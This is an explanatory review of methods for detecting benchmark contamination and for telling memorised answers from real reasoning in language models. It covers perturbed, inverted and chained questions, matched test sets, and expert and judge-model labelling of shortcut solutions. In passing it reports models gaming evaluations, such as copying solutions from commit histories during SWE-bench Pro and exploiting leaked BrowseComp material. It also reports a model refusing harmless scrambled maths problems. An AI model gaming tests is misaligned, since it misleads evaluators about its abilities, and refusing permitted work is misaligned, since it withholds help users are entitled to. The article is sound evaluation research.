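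Wang and colleagues also took models that already reasoned well and trained them on test questions. Most detectors then performed close to chance, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen. Adding test questions only to a short RLVR run did not significantly raise scores, so exposure at that stage does not always inflate them.

RLVR rewards solutions that the model writes itself, so it need not make the test question or a published solution more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, deliberately added test questions to RLVR training and found that likelihood-based tests had average AUCs of 0.42 to 0.53. Their own method, Self-Critique, looks for signs that the model has settled on one route to the answer:

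1. The model solves the question, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The evaluator shows it this solution and asks for a different one.
3. For every token in both solutions, a program calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token.
4. The program compares the two sequences of entropies. High similarity suggests that the model could not leave its first route and counts as a sign of contamination.

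Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one contaminated and one clean question, it ranks the clean one as more likely to be contaminated 30% of the time. The evidence for some benchmarks is also limited. The AUC on AIME 2024 was 0.72, but it was based on only 15 contaminated and 15 clean questions, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.90. A model could also produce two similar attempts at a question it had never seen if the question has only one natural solution.

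*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also tests for reasoning that has become less varied. This kind of test can detect a change in how the model responds as well as possible exposure to the test questions, so it is useful for choosing which solutions to read. It does not show whether the method the model converged on actually derives the answer.

### Corrupting the text slightly

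One way to check for memorisation is to make small changes to a question that leave the task intact. Performance may drop suddenly if the model depends on the exact wording, whereas a model that has learned a general method should decline gradually. Changes that alter the correct answer test something else. This check does not require training data or token probabilities.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used it to measure what they call memorization advantage, the difference between a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. They tested eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. The tasks were writing code, writing tests, repairing programs, finding security flaws and summarising code. Each input had five increasingly altered versions. For written instructions, a language model produced paraphrases; for code, a program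 replaced more and more variable names with random ones. The models answered each version three times, and the researchers calculated:

sensitivity = largest drop in average performance between one level and the next

For example, performance of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 gives a sensitivity of 0.55. An even decline from 0.90 to 0.25 gives 0.13, although the total loss is the same.

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. Sensitivity was 0.4 to 0.7 for test writing and below 0.3 for code summarising. It was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. On Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a set of security fixes, it was below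 0.1 for every model.

These low values are weak evidence that the two benchmarks are clean. Djiré and colleagues note that a model may tolerate changes to a text because it has seen that text very many times. A model that does badly on every version also has low sensitivity, since its performance has little room to fall. High sensitivity is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. StarCoder's training data included both APPS and another benchmark, CodeContest, yet only APPS stood out.

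### Comparing old questions with new ones

An evaluator can write new questions of the same kind instead of looking for traces of contamination. If a model does much better on the old questions, contamination is one possible explanation.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known early example of a new test set built to match an existing one, GSM8K. Human writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was probably no harder.

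Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned the old test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the old questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned from related synthetic data, and that developers can also overfit by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on the benchmark.

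Sampling error alone can produce a gap between two sets of questions. Suppose a model answers 246 of 300 old questions correctly (82%) and 222 of 300 new ones (74%). The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.82 × 0.18/300 + 0.74 × 0.26/300) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.4, or about 1.4 to 14.6 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but contamination is not the only other one. The same scores could come from a model that has seen neither set:

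| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 216 of 240 right (90%) | 30 of 60 right (50%) | 246 of 300 (82%) |
| New set | 162 of 180 right (90%) | 60 of 120 right (50%) | 222 of 300 (74%) |

The model is equally accurate on both sets at each level of difficulty, and the whole gap comes from the new set having twice as many hard questions. Increasing the sample to 3,000 questions in each set would narrow the interval to about 6 to 10 points, but this would only make an evaluator more confident in the wrong explanation. New questions that are easier than the originals can also hide contamination.

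A model that finished training before the old questions appeared can serve as a control. If it scores 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, it has the same 8-point gap, and contamination cannot explain it. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves zero, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the four results are independent. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B and found little difference between the two sets. But both models solve few such problems, so the check could reveal only a large difference in difficulty.

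### Competitions after the training cutoff

Writing matched questions takes a lot of work, so laboratories now often use competitions held after a model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3% for its predecessor. Both models faced the same problems, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the gain. The exam began on 21 March 2026, after the newer model's cutoff, so that model's training data could not have included copies of the problems. However, the data could have included older problems that use the same ideas, and the exam has only six problems.

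The cutoff must also cover every stage of training. A model with an early pretraining cutoff may have been trained on newer questions during fine-tuning or RLVR. Once a competition's problems are public, they can enter the training data of later models, so each exam is useful only for a short time.

### Benchmarks that laboratories have dropped

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Besides the signs of memorisation, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, most commonly tests that rejected correct fixes. Memorisation can help a model pass such flawed tests. For example, one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 mentioned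 the parameter and the software release that introduced it, so knowledge from training helped it meet a requirement that other solvers would have had to guess.

Some laboratories check for memorisation instead of dropping a benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check in which Claude compares each fix with the reference fix and scores it from 0 to 1 for memorisation. Such a check can wrongly flag an obvious one-line fix as memorised.

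OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there in its own tests. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scores had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Searching the training data would not detect this copying, because it happened during the test.

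### Exposure does not determine the strategy

A model may be able to solve a question without help even if the answer has leaked. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that the model had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran the problems again, the model still answered 8 of them correctly. GSM1k provides similar evidence about questions in the training data. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k's new problems than on the older GSM8K problems, but it still solved more than half of the new ones. A few GSM8K questions were in the Llemma models' training data, yet those models scored almost the same on both sets.

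A question that was not in the training data can also reward a shortcut, such as cancelling x in x² = 7x. In SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. A model could pass those tests with an incomplete fix, without having memorized the original fix.

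## Changing the questions so that strategies give different answers

Since exposure does not show which strategy a model used, evaluators can test the strategy more directly by changing the questions so that rival strategies give different answers. An evaluator lists the strategies the model might be using, works out what answer each would give, and writes these predictions down before running the model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, for example, wrote sentences on which a word-overlap strategy gives the wrong label.

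Unless evaluators write down their predictions before the test, they can use opposite results to support the same conclusion. An evaluator who already suspects memorisation can read a large drop in accuracy as proof that the model memorised the questions, and a small drop as a sign that it memorised a whole family of similar questions. The predictions should include the wrong answers that each strategy would give, because a particular wrong answer has far fewer possible causes than a drop in accuracy.

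### One question in three versions

In a GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, use this problem to show how a program can change the numbers. It replaces 48 with 30 and "half" with "a fifth", so the answer becomes 30 + 6 = 36. They warn against a careless edit in which Natalia sells 5 clips in May, because that turns a proportion into a fixed amount and the answer into 35. For an evaluator who wants strategies to diverge, the careless edit makes a useful third version:

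| Strategy | 48 in April, half as many in May | 30 in April, a fifth as many in May | 30 in April, 5 in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the answer | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Template: add half of the first number | 72 | 45 | 45 |
| Template: divide the first number by the second, then add | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| Derivation | 72 | 36 | 35 |

With new numbers, recall and the narrow template give wrong answers, but the broader template still gives the right one. Only the third version of the question distinguishes the broader template from derivation. A model that answers 35 may still be using an even broader pattern that covers both proportions and fixed amounts, so a small drop in accuracy rules out only the listed strategies.

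The third version also shows how an edit can make a question ambiguous. Readers of the original assume without noticing that each friend bought one clip, although this is never stated. The assumption is harder to overlook when the question refers to 30 friends and then 5 clips. Writing "30 clips" avoids the problem.

### New numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is an early and much-cited test of this kind. It turned GSM8K problems into templates that a program could fill with new values, and models lost accuracy on the new versions.

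The clearest sign of recall comes from comparing training and test questions within one benchmark. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs 279 of the hardest problems in MATH with "simple" versions, which usually have new numbers but can be solved by the same method. Some of the originals are from MATH's training questions, which developers may use to train models, and the rest are from its test questions. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the training originals but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On the test questions, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions. Harder numbers cannot easily explain the drop, because it occurred only on the training questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, showed no comparable drop, going from 93.9% to 93.3% on the training questions and from 94.8% to 97.4% on the test questions.

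Larger numbers make the arithmetic longer, so accuracy may drop because of calculation errors even when the model still uses the right method. Hong, Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this in RV-Bench, the benchmark they present in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. They wrote 230 programs, half based on MATH problems and half on LeetCode coding puzzles restated as mathematics. Each program draws new numbers, computes the answer and prints the question. They generated five versions per program, controlled the difficulty by hand, and report that calculation errors did not increase significantly.

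All 33 models did worse on the new versions. On the MATH questions, the losses ranged from 4.5 to 15 points and tended to be smaller for more accurate models. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 57.4% to 46.4%. Slightly harder questions would also lower every model's score, so the more informative measure is the share of questions on which a model solved the original but at most one of the five new versions. This was 6.1% for o3-mini and 16.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had the same figure as o3-mini, 7 of 115 questions. If these were mostly the same 7 questions, faulty or unusually hard new versions would be a more likely cause than four unrelated models having memorised the originals.

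Barker and colleagues automated the whole process. A language model writes the calculation behind a problem as a formula, a program checks that the formula reproduces the known answer, and the formula then gives the answer for the new numbers. They kept the numbers small and discarded doubtful rewrites, which left 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems. On these, GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.8% (a reported drop of 12.2 points), a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6% (a drop of 19.4) and Gemma 4 31B scored 74.2% (a drop of 25.8). On two sets of shorter and more uniform problems, no model's reported drop exceeded 3.4 points.

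The GSM8K drops look larger than they probably are. Barker and colleagues used only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, and measured every model's drop from 100%. But Gemma 4 had solved only 81.4% of the original GSM8K sample, so many of its failures may be on problems that it could not solve before the change either. The selection can exaggerate even GPT-OSS's own drop. If a model solves each question with some probability p, and an evaluator keeps only the questions it solved once, its expected accuracy on a second run of those same questions is:

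average of p² / average of p

This ratio is 100% only if the model always solves or always fails each question, and it is never lower than the model's average accuracy. GPT-OSS solved 94.3% of the original sample, so repeating the unchanged questions could produce an apparent drop of up to 5.7 points. Running every model several times on both versions of each question removes the problem.

### New names, new wording and irrelevant clauses

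*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction of previously seen text, which typically fails when the surface of a question changes more than slightly. Thorough rewording should therefore stop a model from answering by memorisation but not by derivation.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh changed the names in 677 GSM8K problems or wrote the numbers in another form. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers from three small open models changed, and rewriting the numbers had a larger effect than swapping names. These figures need to be compared with how often answers change when the models are run repeatedly on the original questions.

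In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reworded grade-school problems that reasoning models could well have been answering from memory. The models had solved each problem without writing any reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. After the researchers paraphrased and reordered the English text, a 32-billion-parameter model still solved 81% of these problems without written reasoning, and 99% when it could reason first. Recall of the exact wording cannot explain most of those answers, though the model might still have recalled the problems despite the paraphrasing.

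Adding an irrelevant clause tests for a different shortcut, using every number in the question. Suppose Natalia's problem also mentions that 5 of the clips were blue. The answer is still 72, but a model that tries to use every number might subtract 5 and answer 67. *GSM-Symbolic* included questions with irrelevant details, and these lowered accuracy more than new numbers did. The wrong answer is again informative, because a model that answers 67 has used the extra number, whereas one that answers 71 has probably made a slip. The clause must be plainly irrelevant. If it said that 5 clips were broken, a reader could reasonably doubt that Natalia had sold them.

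### A condition that defeats the usual method

Huang and colleagues designed the second half of their benchmark to detect models that rely on solution templates, which can still work when only the numbers change. They made a small edit to each of the 279 problems so that the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edited versions, and a second annotator checked each answer.

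In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them occupy consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours in either order, which gives 20 choices and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36. A model that treats the new condition as "all three sit together" still answers 1/12.

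Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes followed the old reasoning. The rest had other causes, but an accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the simple ones, and 17 of them lost more than 10 points. For example, o1-mini fell from 95.0% to 78.5% and GPT-4o from 62.0% to 39.4%. The drop alone does not measure template matching, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions require more advanced mathematics. Someone who derives every answer would also do worse on them. They therefore read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reusing old methods or assumptions. With 20 errors, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 19% to 64%, which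 is too wide for a useful comparison of the two models.

Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also lower its accuracy on the hard version, because the model followed the example and missed the changed condition. The hard version is the same with and without the example, so its difficulty cannot explain the drop.

### Inverted questions

An inverted question states the original answer and asks for one of the original numbers. For example, if Natalia sold 72 clips altogether in April and May, and half as many in May as in April, how many did she sell in April? A model that works through the problem gets 48. A model that follows the original template, adding half of the first number to itself, gets 72 + 36 = 108, and one that recalls the original answer gives 72.

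*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this change for six mathematics benchmarks and tested 20 open models. A program hides one number in the problem and adds the old answer as a known fact. A language model then rewrites the text as a natural question, and a check confirms that the question has a single answer and does not reveal it.

Models failed the inverted versions of many GSM8K problems that they had still solved with new numbers. A pattern can therefore work for any numbers but in only one direction, although some inverted problems may be harder. The effect often did not show in average scores. Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.0% on MATH-500 both before and after inversion, while Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen models newly failed some problems and newly solved others.

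Inversion can also make problems easier. On AIME 2025, Gemma 3 12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4%, and 14 of the 20 models improved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of questions partly explain such gains. But improvements this large in so many models are unlikely to be due to chance. The hidden number in a competition problem may often be small or round, which would make it easier to guess than the original answer. An evaluator could test this by removing essential facts from the problem and asking models to guess the hidden number.

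### Two questions chained together

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in Scotland. One third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female, so the answer is 6. The second problem is to find the size of Timothy's locker, using 6 cubic inches as the size of Peter's. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

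A model that must solve two problems has two chances to fail. If it solves 90% of each kind, it should solve about 81% of the pairs, provided its errors are independent. Hosseini and colleagues subtracted this expected score:

reasoning gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on first problems × accuracy on second problems)

A gap of zero means that chaining the problems adds no difficulty. GPT-4o fell 1.1 points below its expected score and GPT-4o mini fell 14.2 points below, although the two models scored almost the same on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B fell 27.5 points short. Most models scored about as well on the second problems, with their changed numbers, as on the original GSM8K problems, so Hosseini and colleagues ruled out leaked test questions as the main cause. They attribute the gaps to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem.

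They fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, and for the first 100 steps it improved on both single problems and pairs. By 400 steps its GSM8K accuracy had risen further, but its accuracy on pairs had fallen, so the later model would have looked better on GSM8K alone.

The expected score does not account for the added difficulty of a longer prompt. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in one response and marked only the last. All the open models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate. Pairs of unrelated questions would therefore be a fairer control for chained questions.

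### Unfamiliar symbols and scrambled text

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, studied the sum of two whole numbers. They set out in advance three properties that a model should have if it really carries out the addition procedure:

- Its accuracy should not rise as the numbers get longer.
- It should do equally well on A + B and B + A.
- It should still be able to add when other symbols replace the digits.

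Twelve models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on addition with ordinary digits. When letters replaced the digits according to a fixed code, no model scored above about 7.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. Fine-tuning on addition raised accuracy on digits but mostly did not help with letters, while gains from reinforcement learning carried over somewhat better.

This large drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing digits with letters also adds steps. A model must look up every letter, add, carry and translate the result back, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. People who understand addition would also be slower and less accurate with an unfamiliar code. A model might have a general procedure for adding digits and still fail at translating.

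Swapping the order of the numbers is a better-controlled change, because A + B and B + A contain the same digits and the same carries. On about 20% of pairs, some models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got one order right and the other wrong in at least half of ten attempts. When Yan and colleagues required the same discrepancy in all ten attempts, with random sampling, Llama 3.3 70B failed on 1,771 of 50,000 pairs and Qwen2.5 72B on 25. So the size of the effect depends heavily on the criterion. In many models, accuracy also fell for numbers of 4 to 6 digits and recovered for 8 to 10 digits, which contradicts the prediction about length.

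Golikov and colleagues scrambled the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Their 13 changes include reversing the order of the words, alternating the letters of two problems, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Nearly all the prompts include instructions for undoing the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3 30B, and 53% for Nemotron 7B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. Evaluators should count refusals separately because they give no information about how a model solves problems.

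Much of the remaining loss seems to come from decoding. On the same AIME 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked across the grid in rows and 65% when it snaked up and down in columns. Golikov and colleagues also counted responses that reached the length limit as wrong, and decoding uses up part of that limit. Asking each model to restore the text without solving the problem would show how often it fails at decoding.

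### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that works out the answer or eliminates the wrong options should choose the new option, while one that picks the option most strongly associated with the question should choose one of the remaining wrong options.

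They tested models on MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and on a set of university entrance questions that had never been public. The results for the English versions include:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, option replaced | Private set, original | Private set, option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
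| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a later journal article by Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), reports relative drops in accuracy of 10% to 93% across 16 models. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but recent models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy. Accuracy fell more on the public questions than on the private ones, which suggests that exposure to the questions played some part.

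GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is too low for recall to be the whole explanation. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned from exam questions that "none of the others" is seldom correct. An evaluator can measure this avoidance by replacing a wrong option with the same phrase and counting how often the model chooses it. If a model never chooses the phrase, whether or not it is the correct answer, the model is biased against the wording, and its drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how it solves the questions.

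Relative drops can also make models with low original scores look better. DeepSeek-R1 70B had the smallest drops on the English questions, but it scored only 60% on the original private questions in English, compared with 77% on the same questions in Spanish. Something besides missing knowledge, perhaps a formatting problem, probably lowered the English score and left less room for a drop.

### Checking for the old answer

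The most direct sign of recall is when a model answers a changed question with the original question's answer. Liu and colleagues tested for this by changing one number in problems that models could solve without written reasoning. On the English versions, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems when it had to answer immediately, and to 20% when it could reason first. A problem counted if at least one of ten attempts gave the old answer. About 10% of the edits also left the correct answer unchanged, so Liu and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits.

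Zhao and colleagues found lower rates for inverted questions, with between 0.2% and 2.9% of answers matching the original answer and lower rates on newer benchmarks. A cruder procedure that left the original question in the prompt gave 5.7%, but a model could have answered that question by mistake. Even a well-written inverted question contains the original answer as a given, so a model may copy it from the prompt. Changing a number without stating the original answer avoids this problem.

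Some matches will be coincidences, particularly when the answers are small whole numbers. An evaluator can estimate how many by comparing each wrong answer with the old answer to a randomly chosen other question in the set. If wrong answers match the old answer to the same question no more often than they match the old answer to another question, the matches are not evidence of recall. A model that never gives an old answer may still apply an old method, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer of 1/12 would have shown even if the original problem had seated twelve people.

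 The old answer would then have been 12/220, or 3/55, but the old method applied to ten people would still have given 1/12.

### Separating strategy from difficulty

Testing people on the original and changed questions can show whether a change makes questions harder in general. The GSM1k study timed human solvers on old and new problems, and the same test would suit most of the changes above. It could also check Golikov and colleagues' claim that their scrambled texts are trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule. Human results are an imperfect guide, however, because a change that barely slows a person may split words into tokens that are unfamiliar to a model.

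For a reported gain, the old version of the model is often the best control. Suppose the scores are:

| | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 72% |
| New version | 88% | 73% |
| Gain | 8 points | 1 point |

Both versions are tested on the same changed questions, so the questions' extra difficulty does not by itself explain why the gain nearly disappears. The two gains differ by 7 points. With 500 questions in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the 95% margin of error is also about 7 points, so this result would be borderline. Comparing the versions question by question and averaging over repeated runs would usually narrow the margin.

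### Whether newer reasoning models lose less

Reasoning models usually lose less accuracy than older chat models, but the pattern has exceptions. In Huang and colleagues' test, o1-mini lost 16.5 points between the simple and hard versions, and GPT-4o lost 22.6. But o1-mini's error rate grew by a larger factor. It more than quadrupled, from 5.0% to 21.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 38.0% to 60.6%. A model with near-perfect accuracy can lose few points on slightly harder questions and still make several times as many mistakes, so evaluators should report both scores, not just the difference.

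On RV-Bench's MATH questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.5 points and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 lost 4.5. Inversion also reduced accuracy more for some reasoning models than for chat models. On AgentCoMa, a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with common sense, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 75.0% to 60.5%, while Gemma 3 12B rose from 49.9% to 53.3%. The open models that lost about half their accuracy on scrambled text were also reasoning models.

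Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are poor evidence of how current models solve problems. The newest models tested here, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost little accuracy on average when the text was scrambled. None of these studies tested them on the inverted questions or the changed conditions, which better distinguish a model that applies a broad template from one that derives the answer.

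## Sorting written solutions by strategy

If a model writes out its solutions, an evaluator can read them and sort them by strategy, rather than only inferring the strategy from the model's answers to altered questions. Comparing the results for two versions of a model can reveal a change in the mix of strategies even when both versions have the same score. The labels describe the written method, which may differ from the process that produced the answer.

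### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues define solution hacking as reaching the right answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the ability the problem tests. A solution is a hack if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem's author meant to test? Guessing an unimportant intermediate value does not count.
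- Does it avoid using the tested ability? A valid method that differs from the reference solution does not count.
- Does the solution fail to establish the answer independently? A candidate that fits some of the conditions may have rivals that fit them too.

Trying candidates was legitimate in one chemistry example and a shortcut in another. In the first, a model had to identify a metal salt. It used the data to derive an equation for the metal's atomic mass, tried iron, checked every condition and used the same equation to rule out the other candidates. In the second, the task was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed the 81% and stopped. Thallium carbonate is 87% thallium and thallium nitrate is 77%, so two more short calculations would have excluded both.

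Another example from Ren and colleagues is harder to classify. The problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for those primes. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers around it for primality and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because a numerical search replaced the number-theoretic derivation they expected. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. If the primality tests and the multiplication are correct, the search proves the result, and the answer to the third question is no. The solution is a shortcut only if the question's author wanted to test something other than finding the factors, and neither the question nor its reference answer includes that information. Evaluators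 should therefore decide which methods count for each question before they read any solutions.

Ren and colleagues sort the shortcuts into five types and a residual category:

| Type | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation instead of deriving it |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits |
| Pattern guessing | Works out a few cases and assumes that the pattern continues |
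| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula from memory or plausibility, then fits or checks it |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer, often from memory, and checks only that it fits |
| Other | For example, drops a stated condition and solves the easier problem |

In one physics solution, a model got stuck on the shape of a hanging elastic rope, then recalled that the curve is a parabola and added a two-line justification. This is formula guessing, because the problem tested whether the model could derive the shape.

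The definition suits only questions that call for a derivation. Recall is the intended method for questions that test knowledge, but an early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to such questions.

### Labelling by experts and judge models

Ren and colleagues first prompted a language model to act as a judge by finding the essential steps in a solution, deciding whether the solution was a hack, naming the type of hack and quoting the evidence. They ran this judge on solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then picked 300 solutions for experts to label, 107 that the judge had flagged and 193 that it had cleared, because a random sample would have contained too few hacks. Each solution went to one expert with a doctorate in the subject, who labelled it without seeing the judge's verdict and later reviewed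 the label.

The researchers used 180 of the labelled solutions to refine the prompt and kept 120 for a final test. Their final judge is a panel of the same three models, which flags a solution if at least two vote to flag it. No model votes on its own solutions, so in those cases the other two must agree. The panel does not see the reference answer, which keeps it from treating every wrong answer as a shortcut.

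The published comparison with the experts covers 293 solutions. The counts for each subject follow from the percentages that Ren and colleagues report:

| Subject | Shortcuts, according to experts | Of these, flagged by the panel | Clean solutions, according to experts | Of these, flagged by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 | 34 (76%) | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Physics | 26 | 15 (58%) | 72 | 7 (10%) |
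| Chemistry | 32 | 14 (44%) | 65 | 16 (25%) |
| All | 103 | 63 (61%) | 190 | 32 (17%) |

The panel did well in mathematics and poorly in chemistry, where experts confirmed only 14 of its 30 flags. Detecting a chemistry shortcut often requires calculating the properties of rival compounds, and the judges tended to accept text that read like a derivation. A judge made a similar mistake in mathematics, accepting one model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

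### Measuring agreement

The panel and the experts gave the same label to 221 of the 293 solutions, or 75%. This sounds better than it is, because a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with the experts on 65%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts labeled 35.2% of the solutions as shortcuts, and the panel labeled 32.4% as shortcuts. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would match on "shortcut" for 0.352 × 0.324 = 11.4% of solutions and on "clean" for 0.648 × 0.676 = 43.8%, or 55.2% in total. The observed agreement was 75.4%, so kappa is (0.754 − 0.552)/(1 − 0.552), or about 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

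Judge models can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate. On one sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.81, but their agreement with the experts on the solutions used to refine the prompt was only 0.53 and 0.52. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so an evaluator needs human labels as well as a second model. Judges can also differ in strictness. On the same sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of the solutions, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%.

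Labels for the type of shortcut are even less reliable. Of the 67 solutions that both the original single judge and the experts flagged, they assigned the same type to only 32, with a kappa of 0.21. The judge put 45 in the residual category, while the experts put 27 there. Ren and colleagues report that formula guessing made up 66% of the panel's flagged solutions in physics and answer guessing made up 60% in chemistry. The difference between the subjects is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

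### How often models took shortcuts

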